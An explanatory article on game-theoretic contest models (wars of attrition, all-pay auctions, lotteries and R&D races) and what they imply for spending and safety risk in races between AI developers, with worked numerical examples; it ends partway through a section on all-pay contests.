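# Many-player wars of attrition, all-pay contests and racing models of AI development

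## What kinds of contest are used to model an AI race?

In economics, a contest is a competition in which several parties spend effort or money to win something that not all of them can have. Konrad's *Strategy in contests* gives examples including litigation, elections, sport, military conflict and research and development. An AI race is a contest in which companies and states each try to be the first to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and a contender in a hurry may neglect safety work. Researchers mostly study it by adapting older models. Biologists developed one to explain conflict between animals, and economists developed others for shrinking industries, lobbying and patents. These models differ in what wins the prize, which affects what happens when another contender joins.

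Suppose three laboratories, A, B and C, compete for one prize worth 100. If n is the number of contenders and m the number of prizes, then k = n − m is the number of contenders who must go without a prize. Here n = 3, m = 1 and k = 2. The prize might go to the lab that stays in longest, spends most or arrives first. Under each rule, theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no contender can gain by changing only its own. In such an equilibrium, all three labs might prefer that they all spent less, but each would be worse off if it alone cut back.

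### Staying longest

In a war of attrition, contenders pay to stay in, and the last one left wins the prize. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) covers the simplest case, with two contenders. Suppose A and B each pay 1 a month to remain. In one lopsided equilibrium, A leaves at once because B plans never to leave, and B can safely plan this because A leaves at once, so neither pays anything.

In another equilibrium, both labs fight, and each uses a mixed strategy, which chooses at random between actions with fixed probabilities. A will leave its exit to chance only if one more month in the contest is worth exactly what it costs. The month costs 1 and brings in 100 multiplied by the chance that B gives up during that month, so B's chance of giving up must be 1 in 100. By the same reasoning, so must A's. This 1 percent a month is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens,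 given that it has not happened yet. Because either lab may quit, the fight ends at a rate of 2 percent a month and lasts 50 months on average. The two labs together therefore spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize. Economists call the share of the prize's value that contenders together spend fighting for it rent dissipation, and here it averages 100 percent.

All this assumes complete information, meaning that the labs know each other's strength. Under private information, each lab knows only its own. Suppose each of two labs values the prize at somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and neither knows the other's value. Levin's formula then gives each lab a definite quitting date, which is later the more it values the prize. A lab that values the prize at 50 would quit after about 19 months, and one that values it at 90 after about 140 months. Neither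 lab needs to randomise, because its rival doesn't know its value and so can't predict exactly when it will quit.

### Spending most

In an all-pay contest, every contender bears the cost of its effort, win or lose. In the strictest version, the all-pay auction, the highest spender always wins. Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, show how close this auction is to the war of attrition. Losers pay their full bids in both. The winner of an all-pay auction also pays its full bid, while the winner of a war of attrition pays only the second-highest bid, because it can stop once its last rival quits. If A, B and C are willing to spend up to 50, 30 and 10, they pay a total of 90 in the auction and 70 in the war of attrition. The all-pay auction is usually applied to arms races and lobbying.

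Spending slightly more than a rival seldom guarantees victory in research, so many models replace the rule that the highest spender wins with a contest success function. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya define this as a function that determines the probabilities of winning and losing from the contestants' efforts. The most common one, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced, works like a lottery in which each unit of spending buys one ticket. Under this function, labs that spend 20, 20 and 10 win with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent.

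Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the equilibrium of this lottery for n equal contenders and a prize of value V, in which each spends V(n − 1)/n². For three labs and a prize of 100, that is 22.2 each. No lab can gain by changing its spending alone. If A, B and C each spend 22.2, A wins a third of the time and makes an average profit of 11.1. If A doubles its spending, its chance of winning rises only to a half and its average profit falls to 5.6. If A halves its spending, its chance falls to a fifth and its average profit to 8.9. Together the labs spend 66.7, two thirds of the prize's value, although drawing lots would give each the same one-in-three chance without any spending.

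### Arriving first

A research race gives the prize to whoever reaches a goal first. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) describes the standard set-up, in which firms invest to make a discovery, the first to make it takes a prize such as a patent, and the others receive less or nothing. If the others receive nothing, the race is winner-take-all.

In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), a firm's spending determines its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery if it hasn't already. The firms' rates add together, so if one lab with a 2 percent chance a month waits 50 months on average, three such labs working separately produce the first discovery after about 17. Each lab's chance of being first equals its share of the combined rate, as in Tullock's lottery with rates in place of tickets, but the race also models when the discovery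 happens. The model is memoryless, so a lab with five fruitless years behind it is no nearer the discovery than a beginner. Doraszelski criticises that assumption, and the effect of a lead depends heavily on whether a model keeps it.

AI development has features of a war of attrition, an all-pay contest and a race. A developer pays for staff and computing power every month it stays in business, tries to outspend rivals on chips, and hopes to reach some level of ability before they do. Modellers choose the form that suits their question, and sometimes one form turns into another. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms push a technology forward for profit while the danger is small. When the danger is large and each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each firm would like to be the second to stop.

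### Buying speed with safety

The danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests how AI race models differ from the older ones. In an AI race model, a contender can go faster by being less careful, and a resulting disaster may harm others too.

A laboratory game with human players shows the trade-off between safety and speed in its simplest form. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a safe move takes a player one step forward and costs 1, an unsafe move takes the player one and a half steps, and the prize for winning the race is 100. The game lasts nine rounds on average, enough for a player who always moves safely to advance 9 steps and one who always moves unsafely to advance 13.5. Unsafe moves carry a risk of a setback. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which extends this type of race to more than two companies, only a company that finishes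 in front faces that risk, so losing companies suffer no extra penalty for unsafe moves.

The safety–speed trade-off is how much speed, or how much chance of winning, a developer gains by giving up a unit of safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models it with a contest success function for two countries. When both hold back, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the capability gap and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. This chance is 50 percent with no gap and 73 percent with a gap equal to σ. A country that races while the other pauses lowers its safety from 1 to a level s, which the paper sets at 0.85, and multiplies its odds of winning by e^((1 − s)/σ). If the two countries are equal, racing raises a country's chance from 50 to 73 percent when σ = 0.15 but only to 54 percent when σ = 1, so the same loss of safety brings a much smaller advantage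 when the technology is more uncertain.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes its model from ordinary research races by the disaster hazard that the research creates for all the firms. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a catastrophe at any one lab wipes out every lab's stake. In the running example, each of three equal labs expects a third of the 100. If A's haste adds one percentage point to the probability of disaster, the three labs together lose 1 in expected value, and A's share of that loss is 0.33. A will therefore accept risks that the labs would reject if they decided jointly, even if harm to people outside the contest is ignored.

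Contenders may also care who wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that trade safety for a better chance of finishing first, and represents the enmity between them with a number, e. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. Suppose team A is sure to lose to a careful rival unless it accepts a 40 percent risk of disaster, in which case it is sure to finish first. The gamble is worth 0.6 to A. If e = 0, A values the rival's success at 1 and stays careful. If e = 0.5, A values that success at 0.5 and gambles. If e = 1, losing is as bad as disaster, so A would gamble at almost any odds.

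The risk an AI race model predicts depends most on enmity, the capability gap and the number of contenders.

### What more contenders can change

"More competition" can refer to several outcomes, which need not move together as the number of contenders changes. Suppose that each unit a lab spends adds a tenth of a percentage point to its monthly rate of discovery, and that labs do not mind waiting. Loury's research race then has the same equilibrium as Tullock's lottery, so one set of figures can serve for both. Suppose also that a disaster can strike at any time until the discovery, and that the labs ignore this when they decide what to spend. The last two columns differ only in whether the hazard is 0.2 percent a month from each lab or 0.6 percent a month from the field as a whole, however many labs are in it.

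| Labs | Spending per lab | Total spending | Average time to discovery at these rates | Chance of disaster first, hazard per lab | Chance of disaster first, hazard per field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 20 months | 7% | 11% |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 15 months | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 12.5 months | 11% | 7% |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 11.1 months | 18% | 6% |

When more labs compete, each puts in less effort because its chance of winning is smaller, but total effort rises and the discovery comes sooner. Loury obtains both results for research races in general, under a mild stability condition. The highest effort by any single lab also matters, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, however close its rival is. Among identical labs in this lottery, the highest effort equals the effort per lab, so it falls from 25 to 9. When labs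 differ or randomise, it is above the average.

Adding labs can raise or lower the chance of disaster, depending on where the hazard comes from. The chance rises if every lab is a separate source of accidents. It falls if the hazard belongs to the field as a whole, because more labs shorten the period of exposure, but this result depends on assuming that speed is harmless. In Gan's model, racing faster leaves less time for safety research. If the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs, adding labs makes each of them race harder. If each lab brings a fixed hazard of its own, individual labs may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

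### When more effort is welcome

Whether extra effort is waste depends on what it produces. Corchón observes that a planner who cared about social welfare would stop many contests, such as a fight over monopoly rights, and might subsidise others, such as research. Even in research, rivals can put in more effort than is best for them jointly. In *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, Doraszelski (2008) computes an example in which two firms compete for a winner-take-all patent. Each works at nearly twice the rate that would maximise their joint value, and the discovery takes three years on average, compared with about six under a joint plan. If the loser can copy the discovery at once and for free, the firms work too little because each waits for the other, and the discovery takes about seven years, compared with about four under a joint plan.

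But the firms' joint value leaves out the gains to consumers and to other researchers who build on an invention. Doraszelski cites a study of 17 industrial innovations in which the median annual return was 56 percent to society and 25 percent to the innovating firm. Given this gap, a race that seems wasteful when only the firms' returns are counted may still be too slow for society as a whole.

A disaster that harms every contender would add to their losses from racing. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, they would take 69 months. That payoff covers only the labs' own interests. It leaves out what customers would gain from having the technology sooner, which would favour a faster pace,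 and what people with no stake in any lab would lose in a catastrophe, which would favour a slower one.

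## Who gives up first when many contend for a few places?

The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition in 1974 to explain fights between animals. He looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rare alternatives cannot displace once a whole population uses it. As Wang recounts in *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information* (2022), the stable strategy is to draw the waiting time from an exponential distribution, which means leaving at a constant rate however long the fight has lasted. Economists have since applied the model to firms in a market too small for all of them.

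### When everyone's strength is public

Suppose a contender pays c per month to stay in and values the prize at v. As in the earlier example of two equal labs, it will choose its exit time at random only if the expected gain from staying a moment longer equals the cost. The expected gain per month is v times the rival's exit rate, so the rival's exit rate must be c/v. Each contender's exit rate therefore depends on how much its rival values the prize.

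In this equilibrium, the contender that values the prize more is more likely to give up first. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to lab A and 50 to lab B, and each pays 1 a month to stay in. A must leave at a rate of 1/50, or 2 percent a month, to keep B willing to stay, while B must leave at only 1 percent a month to keep A willing to stay. A therefore gives up first two times in three. The fight lasts 33 months on average, and neither lab can expect to profit from it. A, for example, has a one-in-three chance of winning a prize worth 100 and pays 33 on average. Levin finds this strange and suggests that a more realistic equilibrium might have the weaker contender leave immediately.

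Only the ratio of v to c matters, so doubling both a lab's prize and its monthly bill makes it no stronger. The prize is the difference between winning and losing, which on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's scale is the enmity e. Two teams with no enmity have no reason to fight, and doubling e doubles the average length of the fight.

A publicly known spending limit prevents a fight. If B knows that A will run out of money in month 40, B will not quit in month 39, so A would pay for month 39 with no hope of winning and should leave sooner. The same reasoning applies to month 38 and every month before it, so A leaves at the start.

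### One contender too many

Wang extends the model to n contenders for n − 1 places. The contest now ends as soon as any one of them leaves, so each contender compares its own cost with the combined exit rate of all the others. That combined rate must equal the contender's ratio of cost to prize. Solving these conditions together gives contender i's exit rate:

exit rate of i = (sum of everyone's c/v) / (n − 1) − (i's own c/v)

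A contender with a low ratio of cost to prize, which is a strong one, therefore has a high exit rate.

In Wang's example, three firms sell the same product. Their only costs are fixed costs of 39, 40 and 41 per period. After a permanent fall in demand, each firm earns 36 per period before fixed costs if all three stay and 64 if one leaves. The firms therefore lose 3, 4 and 5 per period while all three remain, but after one leaves, a survivor earns 25, 24 or 23, depending on its costs. The formula gives the firms probabilities of 0.524, 0.339 and 0.137 of being the one to leave, so the most efficient firm is almost four times as likely to leave as the least efficient.

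This outcome lowers social welfare both during the fight and after it. Wang puts welfare, counting both profits and the benefit to consumers, at 150 per period during the fight. It would be 177 if the least efficient firm left at once, but only 175 if the most efficient one did. Consumers themselves do better during the fight, because three competing firms charge less than two.

This equilibrium exists only if the formula gives every contender a positive exit rate. It always does with two contenders, but with three, each one's ratio of cost to prize must be smaller than the sum of the other two. The firms in the example meet this condition, with ratios of 0.12, 0.17 and 0.22. If their fixed costs were 61, 62 and 63, they would lose 25, 26 and 27 during the fight and earn 3, 2 and 1 after it. The weakest firm's ratio would then be 27, against a combined 21 for the others, and the formula would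 give it a negative exit rate, which is impossible.

Adding one contender and one place makes the contest longer. If every lab values a place at 100 and pays 1 a month to compete, two labs compete for one place for 50 months on average, three compete for two places for 67 months, and ten compete for nine for 90 months. With more labs, more of them could end the contest by leaving, but each is less willing to leave because it has more rivals who might leave first. The second effect is larger. Accidents don't change the contest's length. If accidents remove a lab at a rate of 0.2 percent a month, and the lab loses only the prize, it lowers its voluntary exit rate by 0.2 percentage points.

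All these results are weakened by the fact that lopsided equilibria, in which one contender leaves at once, also exist. When the number of contenders exceeds the number of places by k, and k is 2 or more, Wang finds equilibria in which k − 1 contenders leave immediately and the rest fight over the places. Those who leave immediately need not be the weakest. Levin describes a case with five contenders for two places in which all five hold out at first, then one leaves and two more follow immediately. When strengths are public, the model allows too many outcomes to predict who will give up.

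### Several too many, with private strength

The answer is more definite when contenders have private information. *The Generalized War of Attrition* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1998) analyses a contest in which m + k contenders compete for m identical prizes. Each contender draws its value v at random from the same distribution and knows only its own draw. A strategy T(v) gives the time at which a contender with value v drops out. Staying in costs 1 per unit of time. From here on, c is the cost per unit of time that a contender still bears after dropping out, until the contest ends.

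Levin explains this second cost with a staff meeting that continues until enough people volunteer for a committee. The prize is staying off the committee. If volunteers must sit and pay attention until the meeting ends, c is 1. If they can do other work in their seats, c is between 0 and 1. If they can go home, c is 0.

The derivation begins with the last stage, when m + 1 contenders remain for m prizes. A contender with value v that is about to leave could stay slightly longer and outlast any rival with a value between v and v + dv. This takes T′(v)·dv units of time, where T′(v) is the rate at which the leaving time rises with the value. Waiting costs one unit per unit of time, so the cost is also T′(v)·dv. Each of the m rivals has a value in that range with probability h(v)·dv, where the hazard rate h(v) is the chance, per unit of value, that a rival's value is v, given that it is at least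 v. If any rival leaves, everyone still in wins a prize. The expected gain from staying is therefore m·v·h(v)·dv, and setting it equal to the cost gives T′(v) = m·v·h(v).

One stage earlier, two contenders too many remain. A contender about to leave can no longer win by waiting a little, because two rivals would have to go in the same short interval. It can only choose the cheaper way to lose. If it leaves now, the last stage begins at once, and it pays c per unit of time while rivals with values between v and v + dv have their turn to leave. If it stays until that band has passed, it pays 1 per unit of time. It will leave on schedule only if both options cost the same, so the band must pass in c times the time it would take in the last stage. Each further contender too many adds another factor of c, and the general result is:

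T′(v) = c^(k−1) · m · v · h(v)

In this formula, k is the number of remaining contenders minus the number of places, so it falls by one with each exit and the contest slows down.

At c = 1, the factor c^(k−1) is 1 for every k. A contender can choose its leaving time at the start and keep to it, however many rivals it has and whoever leaves before it. Dropping out saves it nothing, so it would change its plan only if doing so shortened the contest. Leaving earlier or later does not shorten the contest when everyone else also keeps to a fixed time.

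As c approaches 0, every stage except the last becomes almost instantaneous. The field falls at once to m + 1 contenders, and the k − 1 with the lowest values leave, even though nobody knows anyone else's value. Wang gives Bulow and Klemperer's explanation. If k exits are still needed and a contender is within a short time ε of its planned departure, the cost of waiting is proportional to ε, but the chance of winning in that time is proportional to ε^k. When k is 2 or more, that chance is too small to justify waiting, so the contender leaves now. No symmetric equilibrium exists at c = 0, so the result applies only when c is very small but positive.

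In this model the prizes always go to the contenders that value them most, the opposite of what happens in Wang's example. Wang argues that the two results are compatible. With private values, a given contender would stay longer if its own value were higher. The result for public values compares different contenders whose strengths everyone can see, and the stronger one must leave faster to keep the weaker one indifferent between staying and leaving.

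### How the bill grows with the field

Levin works through a case with three contenders, one prize, values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and c = 1/2. The first contender leaves after 1/24 of a unit of time on average, and the remaining two then fight for another 1/4. In the first stage, all three pay the full cost, a total of 1/8. In the second, two pay the full cost and the one that has left pays half, which adds 5/8 and brings the total to 3/4. If the prize were worth up to 100 and staying in cost 1 a month, the two stages would last about 4 and 25 months, and the contenders would spend 75 between them.

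The prize is worth 3/4 on average to the strongest of three contenders. At c = 1/2, the three together spend that much. At c = 1, the contest lasts 1/3 of a unit of time and they spend 1 in total, a third more than the prize is worth to the winner. With c near 0, it lasts 1/4 of a unit and they spend 1/2.

| Contenders for one prize | Average value to the winner | Length, c near 0 | Total cost, c near 0 | Length, c = 1 | Total cost, c = 1 |
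|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 3.08 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 1.11 | 11.11 |

When c is near 0, all but two contenders leave immediately, however many there are at the start. The total cost still rises with the number of contenders, because the last two are the strongest of a larger group and fight for longer. Rent dissipation rises from 50 percent with two contenders to 90 percent with ten, exactly as in Tullock's lottery.

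When c = 1, ten contenders together spend about twelve times what the prize is worth to the winner. They would all be better off if the contest had never started, but even a contender that places no value on the prize, and so drops out immediately, must keep paying until the others finish.

### Contenders who might never yield

Bulow and Klemperer assume that all values come from one distribution and that contenders with equal values behave alike. Real rivals seldom look identical from the outside, and when they look different, the model can again have multiple equilibria. Many theorists deal with this problem by adding a small chance that a contender will never give up.

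*A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) models two firms that each decide when to leave a market without knowing the other's costs. Either firm might have costs so low that its best choice is to stay for ever, whatever its rival does. As time passes, each firm thinks it more likely that its rival has low costs, because a high-cost firm would probably have left by now. The model has a single equilibrium.

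Levin sets out a version with known values, which Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul used in a theory of bargaining. Suppose again that the prize is worth 100 to A and 50 to B, and that each has a 1 percent chance of being a type that never leaves. To keep each other willing to stay, A must still leave at 2 percent a month and B at 1 percent. After about 230 months, the chance that A is still there would fall to 1 percent, so if A remained, it would have to be the type that never leaves. B would reach that point only after about 460 months. But both must reach it at the same time, because an ordinary contender should quit as soon as it knows its rival will never leave. This can happen only if B leaves at the very start with a probability of 90 percent.

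When either contender might be the stubborn type, the one with less to gain usually gives up first, with hardly any fight. Oddly, this becomes more certain as the stubborn type gets rarer. If each side has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stubborn, B, who has less to gain, leaves at the start 99 percent of the time.

Kambe (2019), in *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type*, extends the idea to any number of contenders when one of them must leave. The equilibrium is again unique, but some contenders may have no chance of leaving for a while. Suppose lab C, which values a place at 200, joins A and B, and the number of places rises from one to two. If C also has a 1 percent chance of never yielding, Kambe's equations give B a 97 percent chance of leaving at the start, up from 90 percent. If B stays, C has no chance of leaving for about the first 115 months,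 while A and B try to outlast each other. If B is still there after that, it must be the type that never yields, and A and C begin trying to outlast each other.

Kambe proves that when contenders are fairly similar, a patient newcomer makes the weakest contender more likely to leave immediately. Kambe also describes a case in which adding a fourth contender has the opposite effect.

Who gives up first can depend more on reputation than on actual strength. *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) models two contenders whose values for winning are private but drawn from commonly known distributions. It adds either a very small chance that a contender cannot leave or a very distant deadline. As that chance shrinks to zero or the deadline recedes to infinity, the contender with the weaker distribution almost always quits at once, even if its true value is higher. Weaker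 here means less likely to produce an extremely high value, which matters because only a contender with such a value could credibly threaten to stay for an extremely long time.

Uncertainty about a contender tends to make it stronger. Myatt (2025) also makes this point in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*. If the values that contenders place on the prize follow normal distributions, a rival with a lower average but a wider spread will win. This gives contenders a reason to spend money on looking committed.

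Myatt's result holds only if the chance of being unable to leave is very small. With a larger chance, the weaker side leaves quickly but not instantly, and contenders that look almost equal fight. Fighting can also persist when market conditions fluctuate. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2023), in *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, find an equilibrium in which two somewhat different firms still have a drawn-out fight. The firm that would recover less by selling its assets may leave each time conditions fall to a certain level, while the other is certain to leave if they fall further. Earlier work had missed this equilibrium and suggested that the slightest difference between two firms would rule out a drawn-out fight in such a market.

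### Large firms and small ones

Firms also differ in size, which everyone can observe. In *Exit*, Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) model an industry where demand keeps shrinking and each firm must either run at full capacity or close. If all firms have the same cost per unit, the largest leaves first.

Suppose demand starts at 100 units a year and falls by 10 every year, and that firms make money only while their combined capacity is no more than demand. A large firm has a capacity of 60 and a small one 30, so together they start losing money after one year. Alone, the large firm could survive until year 4 and the small one until year 7. Shortly before year 4, the small firm will not give up, because it is about to have the market to itself for three profitable years. The large firm knows this, so it would rather leave a little earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point back to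 year 1, so the large firm closes then.

Economies of scale can reverse the order by giving large firms lower unit costs, but Ghemawat and Nalebuff's numerical examples suggest that the advantage would have to be surprisingly big. *The Devolution of Declining Industries* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1990) shows that if firms can cut capacity gradually, the large ones shrink first, until they are the same size as their smaller rivals. *Exit from Declining Industries* (Lieberman, 1990) examined 30 chemical products and found some support for both sides. Most of the firms that left were small, but among plants of equal size, those owned by large multi-plant firms were more likely to close.

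Size has the opposite effect in a young industry where firms' costs fall as they grow. *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025) models firms that enter small, with high costs, and wait for a random innovation that will let them produce at scale. As some succeed, the remaining small firms become less profitable and leave at random times, while the large firms stay. This war of attrition usually unfolds gradually, but the shakeout is more sudden when the large firms have a bigger advantage. In the extreme case, a burst of entry ends in a rapid collapse to a few large firms.

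Beraja and Buera compare this model with data on venture-backed American firms in 155 digital and AI industries. In almost all of them the number of active firms peaked only recently, which they read as a sign that the industries are still early in their life cycle. In the median industry, a firm at the 90th percentile of size is 40 times as large as one at the 10th. In the American car industry the ratio was 33 when the number of manufacturers peaked. This model is a better guide than Ghemawat and Nalebuff's to which AI developers will leave, because AI is a growing market in which scale is valuable.

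### Which costs stop when a developer leaves?

For AI developers that are losing money, c is close to 0. A company that stops building frontier models can stop buying chips and hiring researchers, and it bears none of its former rivals' later losses. Klemperer and Bulow (1999), in the published version of *The Generalized War of Attrition*, call this case a natural oligopoly. If the market had room for three developers, then in their model the field would shrink to four almost immediately, and those four would fight for a long time over which one had to leave.

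Spending that a developer has already promised, such as rent on a data centre it cannot sublet, is not part of c, because the developer owes it whether or not the contest is over. A developer with large commitments of this kind would save less by leaving, so it might hold out for longer than its total spending suggests.

In practice, the number of contenders would probably fall to four more slowly. Bulow and Klemperer's contenders know how many places there are, while an AI developer has to guess. In Beraja and Buera's model, small firms also have a reason to stay other than outlasting rivals, since each may still make the innovation that turns it into a large firm.

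The case c = 1 fits a stand-off in which everyone suffers until somebody yields. In Klemperer and Bulow's example, every firm, including those that have given up on their own proposal, loses money until the industry settles on a technical standard. Farrell and Simcoe describe this process in standards committees, where firms with a stake in a particular technology argue for it or hold out until one side concedes.

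AI developers who share a danger are in a similar position when each would like to be the second to stop, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A developer that stops first saves money, but a disaster that a rival causes could still harm it, so its cost after dropping out is well above 0. The comparison with c = 1 is inexact because Bulow and Klemperer keep each contender's cost constant until the contest ends, whereas each developer that stops may make the race among the rest less dangerous.

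## How much do contenders spend when losers also pay?

In an all-pay auction, unlike a war of attrition, each contender decides its total spending without seeing what the others have chosen, so the winner may spend far more than it needed to. A lab that orders a data centre years before it can train a model there is in a somewhat similar position. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, find every equilibrium of this auction for contenders who know each other's strength.

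### Why no fixed bid is safe

Suppose that labs A and B each value a prize at 100, the higher bid wins, and both pay their bids. No pair of fixed bids is a Nash equilibrium. If both labs bid the same amount below 100, either could bid slightly more and turn an even chance into a certain win. If both bid 100, each loses 50 on average and would do better to bid nothing. If A bids more than B and B bids more than zero, B would do better to bid zero. But then A should cut its bid to almost nothing, and B could win by bidding slightly more. In equilibrium, each lab must therefore choose its bid at random.

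### Equal contenders

Let n labs each value the prize at V, and let F(x) be the probability that a lab bids x or less. A lab that bids x wins if all n − 1 rivals bid less, so its average profit is V·F(x)^(n−1) − x. It will choose at random between several bids only if they all bring the same profit. The lowest bid that any lab makes is sure to lose, so it must be zero, and its profit is zero as well. Every other bid must then also bring a profit of zero, which gives:

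F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n−1))

Bids range from 0 to V, the value of the prize. The labs make no profit on average and one of them always gets the prize, so n labs spend an average of V in total, or V/n each. Rent dissipation is 100 percent for any n of two or more.

The highest bid is below x only if all n bids are, which has a probability of F(x)^n. From this, the average highest bid works out at V·n/(2n − 1). For a prize of 100:

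| Labs | Average total | Average bid | Median bid | Share of bids below 1 | Average highest bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1% | 66.7 |
| 3 | 100 | 33.3 | 25 | 10% | 60 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 6.3 | 32% | 55.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.2 | 60% | 52.6 |

As the number of labs grows, most bid almost nothing and a few bid heavily. With ten labs, the highest bidder spends more on average than the other nine combined. If danger depends on the most advanced lab, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, extra labs reduce the danger only slightly here, because the average highest bid never falls below half the prize. In Tullock's lottery, by contrast, the highest effort falls from 25 with two labs to 9 with ten.

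The total spending of 100 is an average. With two labs, the total exceeds the value of the prize half the time. Its standard deviation rises from 41 with two labs to 65 with ten. In experiments, players often spend more than the theory predicts.

The table assumes that equal labs behave alike, but with three or more labs they need not. Baye and colleagues find a continuous range of other equilibria. In one of them, A and B bid anywhere between 0 and 100, while C stays out half the time and otherwise bids at least 25. At one end of the range, C never bids, and A and B behave as if it did not exist. The average total bid is 100 in all these equilibria, but with three labs the average highest bid ranges from 60 to 66.7. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether a third equal lab changes anyone's behaviour. In the working paper *The All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, Baye, Kovenock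 and de Vries (1990) observe that two equal contenders seem enough to compete away the whole prize.

### Unequal contenders

Contenders may value the prize differently, or one may be better at turning money into progress. Baye and colleagues show that the same model covers both cases. A lab that pays twice as much for each unit of effort behaves like one that values the prize half as much, although the bids then measure effort rather than money.

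Suppose that contender A values the prize at v1, contender B values it at a lower amount, v2, and everyone else values it at less than v2. B will never bid more than v2, so A could bid slightly more than that, win for certain and make a profit of v1 − v2. A's average profit in equilibrium is exactly v1 − v2, although A usually bids less than v2.

Suppose A values the prize at v1 = 100 and B values it at v2 = 50. A chooses a bid between 0 and 50, with every amount equally likely. B stays out half the time and otherwise bids as A does. Any bid in this range gives A an average profit of 50, because each extra unit A spends raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 1 to A. Each unit B spends raises its chance by two points, which are worth 1 to B, so B breaks even on average.

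A third lab that values the prize at 40 has to beat both A and B. If it bid 25, it would have a 50 percent chance of beating A and a 75 percent chance of beating B, so it would win 37.5 percent of the time. That chance is worth 15, less than the 25 it bid, and no other bid would do better than break even. The third lab therefore stays out, and so does every lab that values the prize less.

A spends v2/2 on average. B spends the same when it takes part, which it does with probability v2/v1. Their average total is therefore:

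total spending = (v2/2)(1 + v2/v1)

In the all-pay auction example, total spending is 37.5, and A, the stronger contender, wins three times in four. The war of attrition with the same two values had the odd result that A usually lost, giving up first two times in three.

A capability gap between the top two labs greatly reduces total spending. With A's value still at 100, the total is 85.5 if B's value is 90, and 15.6 if it is 25. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, use differences in value to explain why few groups lobby for a given political favour and why they spend so little compared with what it is worth.

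A newcomer's effect on total spending depends on how its value ranks. If labs A and B value the prize at 100 and 50, a new lab that values it at 40 changes nothing. One that values it at 75 drives B out and raises the total from 37.5 to 65.6. One that values it at 50 ties with B, and the model again has many equilibria. Baye and colleagues show that spending is highest when only one of the tied contenders bids and lowest when they behave alike. Here, the tied newcomer either leaves the total at 37.5 or lowers it, to no less than 36.2, because A bids less.

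### Barring the strongest

If one contender values the prize far more than the others and this gap keeps spending low, excluding that contender can raise spending. *Rigging the lobbying process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) applies this idea to a politician who keeps every lobbyist's contribution and gives a favour to the highest contributor. The politician may collect more by shutting out the lobbyist who wants the favour most. This is called the exclusion principle.

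Suppose three lobbyists value a favour from a politician at 10, 5 and 4.9. If all three may contribute, only the first two do, and together they spend (5/2)(1 + 5/10) = 3.75 on average. If the politician bars the first lobbyist, the other two value the favour almost equally and together spend (4.9/2)(1 + 4.9/5) = 4.85 on average. The highest contribution also rises on average, from 2.9 to 3.3.

A government that wanted to calm an AI race would have the opposite aim. If the three contenders were labs, stopping the strongest would intensify the race. Stopping the second-strongest would reduce total spending only to 3.65, because the third would take its place.

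Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, object that the politician need not give the favour to the highest contributor. The politician could instead announce that the strongest lobbyist wins only if it outspends the others by a set margin. That lobbyist would then add the margin to its usual contribution, and everyone's chance of winning would stay the same. The margin can be almost as large as the gap between the top two values, which is 5 here, so the politician can collect nearly 8.75. A politician who can set such a handicap never collects more by barring the strongest lobbyist.

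Gale and Stegeman also point out that the case for exclusion depends on what the politician knows. If the lobbyists' values are private and independent, and the lobbyists look alike beforehand, the politician does best to admit as many as possible. *Caps on Political Lobbying* describes a more public-spirited reason for favouring the highest spender. Lobbyists who value the prize more spend more on average, so a politician who can't observe their values can use spending as a clue.

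### Several prizes and uneven costs

*All-Pay Contests* (Siegel 2008) extends the analysis to m identical prizes and to contenders whose costs differ in almost any way. Each contender chooses a score, such as a level of technical performance, and the m highest scores win. A contender's reach is the highest score it could choose without making a loss if it were certain to win. Siegel defines the threshold as the (m + 1)th-highest reach. Each contender's average profit is what it would make by winning with a score equal to the threshold, or zero if that would be a loss.

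When the contenders differ only in how much they value a prize, this becomes:

average profit of i = max(vᵢ − vₘ₊₁, 0)

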